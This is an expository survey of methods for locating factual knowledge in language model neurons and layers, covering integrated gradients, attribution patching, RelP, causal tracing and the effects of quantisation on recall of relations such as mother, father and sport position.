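BERT, an older Google model, fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), one prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. The PARAREL templates give an average of 8.63 wordings for each relation. Dai and colleagues score the neurons on each wording and select those with more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. They then keep only the neurons that pass this threshold on a large enough share of the wordings.

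The second filter is meant to remove neurons that respond to a particular word or sentence structure. It can't remove a neuron that simply promotes "Dublin", because every wording of the prompt has the same answer. The to-do list for the open-source replication *knowledge neurons* includes a remedy, adding negative examples in which the same wording expresses a different fact.

Dai and colleagues start the required share at 70% and, for each relation, adjust it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. Their final average of 4.13 therefore results largely from this adjustment and is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

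For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the neuron's activation as its score. This baseline ignores the answer completely.

| | Attribution score | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of one relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in correct probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
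| Change in correct probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in the last two rows are relative, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. Four neurons out of 36,864 clearly matter more than one would expect by chance. But the correct answer keeps about 70% of its probability without them, so they are probably not the only place where BERT stores the fact. The fall is also partly built into the method, since the score measures how much probability the model gains as these activations rise from zero. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, because it takes them outside the range that the score covers. Doubling raises the probability about as much as zeroing lowers it, which suggests that these neurons were mostly far from saturation.

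The replication used a different version of BERT (one that ignores capital letters) and got similar results, except that suppressing a fact's neurons affected supposedly unrelated facts a little more than in the original. According to the replication's README, this may be because some of the "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact.

Dai and colleagues also checked when the neurons fire on ordinary text. They collected 210,217 passages from the web that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. On these passages, the average activation of the fact's neurons was 0.485. On passages that contained the subject but had a random word blanked out, it was 0.019, and on random text it was −0.018. The baseline's neurons were about equally active on all three kinds of text, with averages of 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

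In that comparison, the passages that express the fact are also the ones where the missing word is the answer, so a neuron for the word "Dublin" would pass the test without encoding anything about Ireland. Individual examples with the same missing word are more informative. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and 1.27 on one that called it perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland. "Dublin" is the missing word in both, so the relation seems to matter too. But BERT can also predict the word more confidently from the first sentence, and a neuron that tracks this confidence would show the same difference. Later work on grammar gives another reason to doubt that such neurons are specific to facts.

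### Integrated gradients in larger models

The method needs some adjustment for models that write text from left to right. The replication scores neurons at the last position of the prompt, and if the answer has several tokens, it computes the gradients for each token and averages them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) developed another variant for different architectures and for multilingual models.

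*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) provides the most useful test in recent models, because it selects the neurons on one set of questions and tests them on another. The test questions combine two facts. For example, to answer who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice, a model has to get from the car to General Motors and from there to Mary Barra. The researchers found the neurons for each fact separately, using more than five wordings of a simple question, and then zeroed them while the model answered the combined question.

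| Share of correct answers that became wrong | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons for the first fact zeroed | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Neurons for the second fact zeroed | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Both sets zeroed | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Random neurons zeroed | 9% | 26% | 4% |

The neurons for the first fact (first row) help the model produce "General Motors", which is only an intermediate answer, so their effect on the combined question can't come only from promoting the final answer. In Llama-2-7B, however, random neurons already spoil a quarter of the answers, and the selected neurons have a much smaller advantage than in the other two models.

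Yu and Ananiadou argue that gradient methods take too much computation for models with millions of neurons. In Llama-7B, integrated gradients with 20 steps for each of the 32 layers take 640 forward and backward runs per prompt, even when each layer is scaled as a whole. The contribution score takes one forward run. Newer methods try to account for the indirect effects while avoiding most of this computation.

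### Attribution patching

Attribution patching goes back to a single gradient but changes the baseline. Instead of comparing a neuron's activation with zero, it compares it with the activation on a second prompt. Let $n(x)$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $n(x')$ its activation on the other one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the estimated effect of copying the second activation into the first run as

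$$\hat c = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

where $L$ is the quantity we care about, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, and the gradient comes from the original run. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every component in the model. Activation patching gives the true effect, but it needs a separate run for each component.

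The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly. In our first example, replacing 4 with 0 gives an estimated change in probability of −0.14, but the true change is −0.96. If we take $L$ to be the exponent $2w - 4$, which acts as a logit, the estimate is −8, which is exact. Scoring logits therefore avoids the saturation caused by turning scores into probabilities, but it doesn't remove the nonlinearity inside the network, in the activation functions, attention and normalisation.

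These can ruin the estimate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The second sentence of each pair swaps the two names, and the model has to name the recipient. Although $L$ was a logit difference, attribution patching's estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had almost no correlation (0.006) with the true effects measured by activation patching.

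### What a different baseline does to the ranking

A neuron can get a nonzero score only if its activation differs from the baseline, so the choice of second prompt determines which neurons can score. In an invented example, three neurons each add 1 to the logit of "Virginia" for every unit of activation. One responds to the word "mother", one to Demi Moore, and one only to the two together. We subtract the baseline activation from the original one so that helpful neurons get positive scores.

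| Neuron responds to | Activation, Moore's mother | Activation, Paltrow's mother | Activation, Moore's father | Score against zero | Score against Paltrow's mother | Score against Moore's father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mother" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Demi Moore | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each baseline ranks the neurons differently. With a baseline of zero, the neuron most specific to the fact ranks last, behind two that are also active for many other questions. Taking the baseline from a prompt about another person's mother removes the relation neuron from the ranking, and taking it from a prompt about Moore's father removes the subject neuron. Only the neuron that requires both the subject and the relation still scores with both of these baselines. That makes it a better candidate for storing the fact, though a late-layer neuron that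 only amplifies "Virginia" would also score with both.

This is a reason to be cautious about Dai and colleagues' results. Their baseline is zero, so a neuron for capitals in general can get a high score on a question about Ireland. The 1.23 neurons that two facts of the same relation share on average may be general neurons of this kind.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the formula of attribution patching but replace its gradient. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), treats parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the factor by which normalisation divides. The rules for this come from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation.

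The Swish activation function in a gated MLP layer shows why this helps. Its lowest value is −0.28, near $z = -1.28$. The gradient there is zero, so the ordinary method would give the input no credit, even though changing the input to zero would change the output from −0.28 to 0. RelP treats Swish as $z$ multiplied by a fixed fraction, here 0.22, and correctly credits the input with −0.28.

Gated neurons need a separate rule because gradient times value counts their output twice. If a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, each factor gets a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the actual output of 6.

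On the sentences about giving, RelP raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same amount of compute. It also beat attribution patching in seven other models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, the test scored whole MLP outputs, and the answer was a name already in the prompt. The results show that RelP approximates patching well when a model copies a name, but not how well it ranks single neurons when the model has to recall one.

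Experiments on grammar have tested the neuron rankings. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet". They used a version of RelP that needs no second prompt. It multiplies each activation by its modified gradient, which in effect compares the activation with zero. They ranked the neurons on 400 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 192 new pairs. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages should remove the model's preference for the right verb, and copying their activations from the plural sentence into the singular one should reverse it. By the end of their analysis, 18 of the model's 131,072 MLP neurons and one attention head were enough to account for most of the effect.

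So a ranking made with a zero baseline can pass a test that uses a second prompt. Grammar may be an easy case, though, because a neuron for plural subjects is relevant to thousands of sentences, while one for Demi Moore's mother would be relevant to very few.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons can control verb agreement. They also traced how the model answers questions closer to factual recall, which lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented single steps, such as the one from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. This is evidence that the neurons control the answer, but it doesn't show that they store which state each city is in.

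### Matryoshka attribution

All of these methods score components by a formula and find out afterwards whether the top ones suffice. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores to pass that test. Every component starts with a score of 0. At each training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and turns the scores $s_i$ into weights between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i + c_k)}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

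The shift $c_k$ makes the weights add up to the budget. Each component then outputs $\alpha_i$ times its normal value plus $(1-\alpha_i)$ times its value from a second prompt. If this weakens the model's preference for the original answer, training adjusts the scores.

If three components score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives them about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the components that matter in a small set remain in every larger one, like the nested dolls in the name.

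The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start all scores are equal, so all components move together from the second prompt's values towards the original ones. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of basic gradient descent, the expected scores match integrated gradients along this path, up to a constant shift and a weighting by budget. Further training can account for how components behave when others are missing, as with the two neurons that could each produce the answer alone.

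They evaluated it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest with values from a second prompt and measures how much of the preference for the right answer remains. On the public leaderboard, the version that ranks connections between components averaged 5.6, and the runner-up 1.95. Sets of components that matched the full model's preference at every size would score about 1. Higher scores are possible because removing components that work against the answer makes the preference stronger than in the full model. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the chosen components behave like the model. The method also has an advantage because it trains on the quantity that the benchmark measures.

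Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and rewards large sets too much. They add a second measure, which counts how often the right answer still ranks above the alternative and gives more weight to small sets. They also extend the benchmark to single MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, where they report strong results on both measures.

The evidence is weaker for facts. The tasks cover naming a recipient, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and verb agreement, but none involves completing a triple like (Demi Moore, mother, Virginia King). The compared methods' results also differ most for the MLP layers, where researchers have looked for facts.

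## In which layers do the contributions fall?

Researchers have placed the components that matter for factual recall at very different depths. Dai and colleagues used a gradient method and found most of BERT's knowledge neurons in its topmost layers, while Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score selected neurons in the second half of Llama-7B. Another gradient method identifies mainly middle layers, and causal tracing identifies MLP layers about a third of the way up. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different kinds of effect at different tokens of the prompt.

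### Log-probability scores at the last token

*ACE*, a paper about editing facts, computed the contribution score for every layer of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, on the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". The scores were concentrated in the deeper layers but low again in the last few. The highest-scoring neuron the paper lists is in layer 29. Its top tokens are forms of "basketball", and its score of 1.15 means it alone roughly triples the probability of the answer. For editing, *ACE* treats layers 28 to 32 as the ones that supply answers and layers 25 to 27 as the ones that activate them.

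The last layers' low scores are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that these layers produce the model's output and don't store the fact. The score is higher for layers where the answer is still improbable, so the last layers could score low regardless of their role. The layers that score highly could also be amplifying an answer that attention brought from an earlier token. The profile of scores across layers also comes from a single prompt.

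An ablation on the same prompt supports the narrower claim that the output depends on neurons that promote the word "basketball", whether or not those neurons store the fact. When the researchers removed 27 neurons whose top tokens included the correct answer, the model got it right in only 3.2% of 1,000 samples. When they instead removed 27 other high-scoring neurons, whose top tokens didn't include the answer, the model was still right in 59.4%.

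*ACE* also ranks the layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, for eight types of knowledge. For nationalities, the top nine MLP layers all lie between 15 and 26, while for authors the top four are layers 7 to 10. However, the rankings look unreliable. For languages and for sports teams, the paper lists the same top layers in the same order for MLP and attention. Elsewhere it places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28, 29 and 30, although the model has only 28 layers.

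### Query-relevant neurons

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, used gradients and found the contributions at a different depth. In their method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), they start from the integrated gradients of Dai and colleagues and then try to remove neurons that are active for many questions.

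They first turn each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model answers with a single letter even when the real answer is long. They write three versions of the prompt and shuffle the options. Then they compute integrated gradients and apply the same threshold as Dai and colleagues. To favour neurons that few questions share, they multiply each score by

$$\log \frac{|C|}{n_i + 1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n_i$ is the number for which they selected neuron $i$. With 100 questions, the factor is 3.5 for a neuron selected twice, 1.3 for one selected 25 times and 0 for one selected 99 times. Finally, they take the top 20 neurons for each question and drop those that appear for more than 30% of all questions. This leaves 12 to 17 neurons per question on average.

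In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, most of these neurons were in layers 15 to 18, with another group around layer 30. The last filter removed neurons that promoted option letters, punctuation and common words such as "and", and these tended to be in the top layer. The filtering therefore partly explains the concentration in the middle layers. Asking the model to answer with a letter probably adds to it, because a late neuron that promotes "Virginia" contributes little when the answer is "B".

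The filters seem to make the selection more specific. Chen and colleagues tested this on 600 questions in six languages about facts such as birthplaces and employers. Suppressing the selected neurons changed the probability of the correct answer 36 times as much for related questions as for unrelated ones. Without the final filter the ratio was 8.5, and with their adaptation of Dai and colleagues' method it was 1.8. But the unrelated questions came from other fields, which in this dataset presumably means other languages, so a neuron that responds to French in general could also produce a high ratio. On questions from school subjects such as biology and geography, the ratio was only 5.6.

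### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares all the tokens of a prompt, including those of the subject. Meng and colleagues applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
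2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model can no longer tell reliably which building the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace the vector at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute their outputs as usual.

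The effect of the restored vector $h$ on the answer $o$ is the probability it recovers:

$$P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues call this an indirect effect, because it reaches the output through later layers. Like neuron A's effect in the two-layer example, it is a total effect, but they measure it by restoring an activation in a damaged run instead of removing one from a normal run. They repeat the procedure with ten noise samples per prompt and average the results.

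The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring vectors helped in two places. One was in the late layers at the last token, which is unsurprising because the model reads its prediction from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Needle" in the example. Restoring a single vector there, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, or almost half of the loss. (An appendix gives the restored probability for this layer as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

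That vector contains everything the earlier layers have added. To separate the effect of the MLP layers from that of attention, the researchers restored only the outputs of one type of layer. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive ones at a time. At the last subject token, the best window was centred on layer 17 and recovered 6.6 points, whereas attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the best window of ten attention outputs was centred on layer 32 and raised the probability to 16.5%.

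These are averages, and the best place varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed window. Some of that difference comes from choosing the highest of many noisy results.

In a further test, a vector was restored at the last subject token while the outputs of the MLP layers above it were frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring them higher up worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention outputs made no such difference. So the answer depends on what the MLP layers in between do at this token.

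The role of these MLP layers is less certain. The noise hides the identity of the subject, so a restored vector could help by identifying the Space Needle to later layers, even if it contained nothing about Seattle. The MLP layers might be recalling facts about the building, or they might be combining "Space" and "Needle" into the name of a particular building. Meng and colleagues favour the first interpretation, and propose that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and that any one of these layers could equally well hold a given fact.

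They found a similar pattern in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, more than most models in this research. In both, however, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token than it did in GPT-2 XL.

### Three stages of recall

Information about the subject still has to get to the last token, and only attention can move it there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, therefore blocked attention between chosen tokens and measured how much the answer suffered. They used about 1,200 correctly completed prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$ is

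$$\alpha_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{rc'} + M_{rc'})}$$

where $s_{rc}$ measures how well the two positions match. Setting $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from $c$ to $r$ in that layer. Information might already have moved to another token and arrive from there, so the researchers blocked several consecutive layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

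Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the drop is unrelated to the fact, because these models rely on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When attention to the first token was left intact, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%, but both peaks remained.

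From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues propose that recall has three stages. For "Beats Music is owned by", they would be:

1. At "Music", the early MLP layers add many associations of the company to the residual stream.
2. Attention carries information about the relation from "owned" to the last token, "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention at "by" uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

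To test the first stage, the researchers collected about 1,100 tokens for each subject from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it. They then used the vector at the last subject token to rank the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were in this collection. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token reduced the share in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing ten attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

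This test relies on the logit lens, so some of the rise could come from a change in how the vectors represent tokens. Geva and colleagues accept that the projection is approximate but think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend. They also found that the model needs the enriched vectors. When they made attention read the subject's vectors from an early layer instead, it extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

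For the third stage, they counted an extraction whenever a layer's top output token at the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. When attention extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th in the subject's vector on average. Attention therefore seems to select the association that fits the relation, since it doesn't just copy the subject's strongest one.

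Some of the knowledge may even lie in the attention weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights map a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. For example, one head maps "iPod" to "Apple", and others map "Sven" to "Swedish" and "van" to "Dutch". The last two are good guesses from a name alone, whereas "Virginia" could not be guessed that way from "Demi Moore".

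### The words for the relation

Causal tracing usually adds noise only to the subject, so it can't show what the relation contributes. Noise on "Demi Moore" doesn't affect a neuron that responds only to "mother". Meng and colleagues also tried adding noise to tokens after the subject and got much the same results. But in "The mother of Demi Moore is named", "mother" comes before the subject, so this variant doesn't test the word's contribution either.

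*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) adapts tracing to the relation's tokens. Based on the results, the researchers placed the relation in the fifth MLP layer, much earlier than the layers that matter at the subject, and edited it there. Choosing a layer for an edit doesn't show that the relation is stored only in that layer, but the early position fits what Geva and colleagues found. When they made attention use the non-subject tokens' vectors from before the first layer, it extracted the answer for only 5% of prompts. With the vectors from just after the first layer, it did so for 59%, close to the normal 68%. The vectors for the relation's words are thus almost ready after one layer, while the subject's vector keeps gaining useful information for much longer.

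Word order could matter too. In "The mother of Demi Moore is named", attention can bring "mother" to the position of "Moore", so the MLP layers there could in principle look up the mother's name directly. In "Demi Moore's mother is named", "mother" comes after "Moore", so the MLP layers at "Moore" can only add associations that might become useful later. Geva and colleagues separated prompts that begin with the subject from prompts where it comes later, and found that the subject's information moved to the last token in the same range of layers in both cases. They did not test whether the early MLP layers recall different things in the two cases.

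### Matching the position and the effect

| Method | Token position | Kind of effect | Model | Layers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (Dai and colleagues) | Blank for the answer | Total | BERT-base, 12 layers | Topmost |
| Contribution score (Yu and Ananiadou) | Last token | Direct | Llama-7B, 32 layers | 17 onwards |
| Contribution score (*ACE*) | Last token | Direct | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Deep, but low in the last few |
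| QRNCA (Chen and colleagues) | Last token, before an option letter | Total | Llama-2-7B, 32 layers | 15–18 and around 30 |
| Causal tracing, attention (Meng and colleagues) | Last token | Total | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Window centred on 32 |
| Blocking attention to the subject (Geva and colleagues) | Last token | Total | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Middle to upper |
| Causal tracing, MLP (Meng and colleagues) | Last subject token | Total | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Window centred on 17 |
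| Zeroing MLP layers (Geva and colleagues) | Last subject token | Total, on the subject's vector | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Early |
| Relation tracing (*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*) | Words for the relation | Total | GPT | Fifth |

At the position where the model gives its answer, every method finds important layers in the middle or upper part of the network. The early layers appear only in the rows for the subject and the relation. Causal tracing finds both groups in the same model with the same kind of effect, so the main conflict largely disappears when we compare results at the same position.

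The three-stage account also explains why few early neurons have high contribution scores. Until attention has moved information about Demi Moore to the "named" position, an MLP layer there can promote first names in general but has no information that favors "Virginia". In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most such information arrives in the middle to upper layers. If Llama-7B works similarly, its high-scoring neurons should begin about halfway up, as Yu and Ananiadou found.

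Applying the contribution score at the subject's own position doesn't solve the problem. For the Tim Duncan prompt, *ACE* reports an MLP score of 0.85 at the final "of" but only 0.0014 at "Duncan". The score at "Duncan" measures whether the model would predict "basketball" immediately after "Tim Duncan", which is unlikely even if the vector there contains much about his career. At "plays", where "basketball" is a natural next word, the score is 0.99.

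The late neurons can also depend on earlier ones at the same position. In another experiment, *ACE* tested GPT-J on questions that combine two facts, after removing the 100 strongest query neurons from each of two middle layers. Performance fell by 46% for one layer and 62% for the other. The number of active value neurons dropped from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19.

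### Differences that remain

Integrated gradients point to the top layers of BERT but mainly to the middle layers of Llama-2-7B. Token position doesn't explain this difference, since both studies measure total effects at the position where the model gives its answer. The option letters and the removal of common neurons probably explain part of it, since both reduce the share of late neurons. The models also differ. BERT reads the text on both sides of the blank and has only 12 layers. Separating these causes would require running both methods on the same model with the same questions.

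At the subject's last token, Meng and colleagues emphasise middle MLP layers and Geva and colleagues early ones. Part of this gap comes from labelling. Both groups changed ten layers at a time, but Meng and colleagues label a window by a layer near its centre, and Geva and colleagues by its first layer. The window that Meng and colleagues label 17, for example, covers layers 13 to 22, so Geva and colleagues would label it 13. The interventions also favour different depths. Zeroing early layers disrupts the input to every layer above them, so it can do a lot of damage even if the associations come from higher layers. Restoring an early layer's output helps only if later layers can still use it while much of their other input is corrupted.

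The type of model may also matter. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), the early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, whereas models based on Qwen rely more on attention than on MLP layers. Most of the evidence for the three-stage account comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the account may describe newer models less well, including the Qwen models in which other researchers have looked for knowledge neurons.

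None of the experiments at the subject's last token isolates a neuron that holds a fact. Ten MLP layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons, and restoring or zeroing them together can't show whether a few of them or thousands produce the effect. Geva and colleagues examined some of the strongest neurons by hand. One in layer 4, which was active for the ice hockey player Brett Hull, had "Athletics", "League", "Hockey" and "NHL" among its top tokens. Another in the same layer, active for Leonard Bernstein, promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". The researchers selected these examples and did not measure how common such neurons are. Both neurons promote words that would suit thousands of athletes or musicians, so neither could supply a fact specific to one person, such as their mother's name.

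## How do the scores differ between father, mother and sport position?

A neuron that promotes hockey words helps a model name a player's position but not his mother, so we might expect the contribution scores for the two questions to differ. Wang and colleagues computed the scores separately for several relations, including father, mother and sport position. They wanted to find out how compressing a model affects the facts it has learned, so they designed their plots to compare versions of one model. Using the same plots to compare relations takes more care.

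### Recall before compression

The percentages of facts that the uncompressed Qwen2.5 models recall, for the three relations and three others, are:

| Relation | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 39 | 59 | 59 | 69 |
| Father | 45 | 63 | 65 | 74 |
| Sport position | 66 | 76 | 68 | 78 |
| Occupation | 33 | 47 | 49 | 56 |
| University | 47 | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Continent of a landmark | 87 | 85 | 86 | 93 |

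All four models score four to six percentage points higher on fathers than on mothers, and higher still on sport positions. The gap between mothers and sport positions shrinks from 27 points in the smallest model to 9 in the largest. For Llama3-8B, Wang and colleagues report only the overall score, 77.6%, which is close to the largest Qwen model's 78.3%.

The scores for father and mother are the most comparable, since in both cases the subjects are people and the answers are people's names. The small gap between them may arise because texts about famous people mention fathers more often, but a model can also guess some fathers' names from the subject's name. For example, Robert Downey Jr.'s father was called Robert, so a model that copies the subject's first name gets the answer right. Counting the answers that appear in the subject's own name would show how much of the gap comes from copying.

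### What the score plots compare

Wang and colleagues plot contribution scores for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, and four relations: father, mother, sport position and the continent of a landmark. They do not plot the other 22 factual relations or the Qwen models with 14 billion or more parameters.

For each relation, the plots show how much each attention and MLP layer's score drops after compression. A peak marks a layer whose score drops a lot, which may not be a layer that contributes a lot. Suppose compression lowers the score of layer 20 from 2.0 to 1.9 and that of layer 25 from 0.6 to 0.3. The plot would peak at layer 25, although layer 20 contributes far more both before and after compression. We therefore can't use the peaks to decide whether a model recalls mothers at a different depth from sport positions.

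They also plot the average score of the 300 highest-scoring MLP neurons, which are less than 0.1% of the MLP neurons in either model, and the number of high-scoring neurons in each layer. A neuron counts as high-scoring if it scores at least as high as the uncompressed model's 300th-ranked neuron. That model therefore has about 300 high-scoring neurons for every relation, even if recalling sport positions depended mostly on ten neurons and recalling mothers depended on thousands.

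A better measure of concentration is the share of the total score that the top neurons hold. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, report this share for questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?". They used attribution patching to estimate how much the change in each neuron's activation from adding "not" favoured the new answer over the original one. In Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, the top 1% of the neurons in the later layers (3,533 neurons) held 39.7% of the total positive score. The same small set tended to rank highly across datasets and types of answer. If factual recall works similarly, the top-300 lists for father and sport position could share many neurons that have little to do with either relation. But the neurons that change an answer under negation may not be the ones that supply the original answer.

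The sets of people differ as well. Wang and colleagues keep only the facts a model gets right, which for Qwen2.5-7B would leave roughly 390 mothers, 450 fathers and 630 sport positions. The people whose mothers a small model can name are probably more famous than the average athlete in the dataset. A difference between two plots could therefore reflect how often the people appear in the training text, even if the model handled both relations the same way.

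### Compression as a test of stability

Wang and colleagues compressed the models using three quantisation techniques, which round each weight slightly. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights to limit the resulting error, AWQ protects the weights that matter most for unusually large activations, and the software library bitsandbytes converts weights to low-precision numbers without retraining. If a difference between relations is a stable property of a model, it should remain after this rounding.

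Mothers have the lowest recall of the three relations and sport positions the highest in 23 of the 24 model versions (four Qwen models, each with one uncompressed and five compressed versions). Compression to 8 bits per weight changes recall for the three relations by at most two points. Compression to 4 bits lowers it by an average of 5.1 points for mothers, 4.5 for fathers and 3.2 for sport positions.

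These averages leave out the 4-bit GPTQ version of the 14-billion-parameter model, whose overall recall falls from 73% to 25%. It recalls only 1% of mothers, 7% of fathers and 5% of sport positions, but still recalls 79% of capitals and 92% of countries' languages. The same technique lowers the recall of the two larger models by less than two points, so something probably went wrong with this version. Guessing at random among a dozen sport positions would give about 8%, more than the 5% it recalls, so it may often fail to produce a position at all.

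Wang and colleagues conclude that compression does more damage to relations that a model recalled less well beforehand. The comparison between mothers and the continents of landmarks fits this conclusion, since recall of the continents falls by only 1.4 points on average. But all four models start with lower recall for people's occupations than for their mothers, and recall of occupations falls by only 1.5 points. Recall of universities also starts low and falls by 1.4 points. A relation's initial recall is therefore a poor predictor of its loss. Facts with a rare answer may be easier to damage, because if "Virginia" becomes slightly less likely, many other first names could overtake it.

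A larger loss also affects the layer plots. The layer scores add up to the total rise in log-probability. If compression lowers the final probability of "Virginia" from 0.4 to 0.1 and leaves the starting probability unchanged, the scores must fall by 1.39 in total. A relation that loses more facts will therefore tend to show larger drops somewhere in the network, even if compression damages every layer in the same way for all relations. Choosing facts that the uncompressed model gets right also makes the drops larger, because some of those facts were lucky answers that any small change could undo.

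Compression can also raise a measured score. On questions that combine two facts, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is, Wang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B answered 4% correctly before compression with GPTQ and 21% after. Rounding the weights can't have added facts to the model. It more likely changed how the model phrases its answers, which can change a recall score even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

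### Few positions and many names

A sport has only a few positions, but there are thousands of first names. This alone would produce different scores, even if the model looked up both facts in the same way. Let $K$ be the number of possible answers and assume that they are equally likely. The total contribution then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{end}}}{p_{\text{start}}} = \log\frac{1/K}{p_{\text{start}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{end}}}{1/K}$$

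The first term takes the answer from its starting probability to that of a guess among the $K$ options. Neurons that promote all positions, or all first names, can supply this part without any information about the person. The second term takes the answer from a guess to its final probability, which requires something that distinguishes this person from others. In an invented example, the answer starts at a probability of 0.00001 and ends at 0.9:

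| Part of the rise | 10 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a guess | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| From a guess to 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Total | 11.4 | 11.4 |

With ten options, about 19% of the total has to come from information about the person, compared with 60% for a thousand options. So the top neurons for sport position could be mostly neurons for sport positions in general, while the list for mothers would have to include more neurons that depend on the individual. In both cases, some answers are more common than others, so a model can do better than a random guess.

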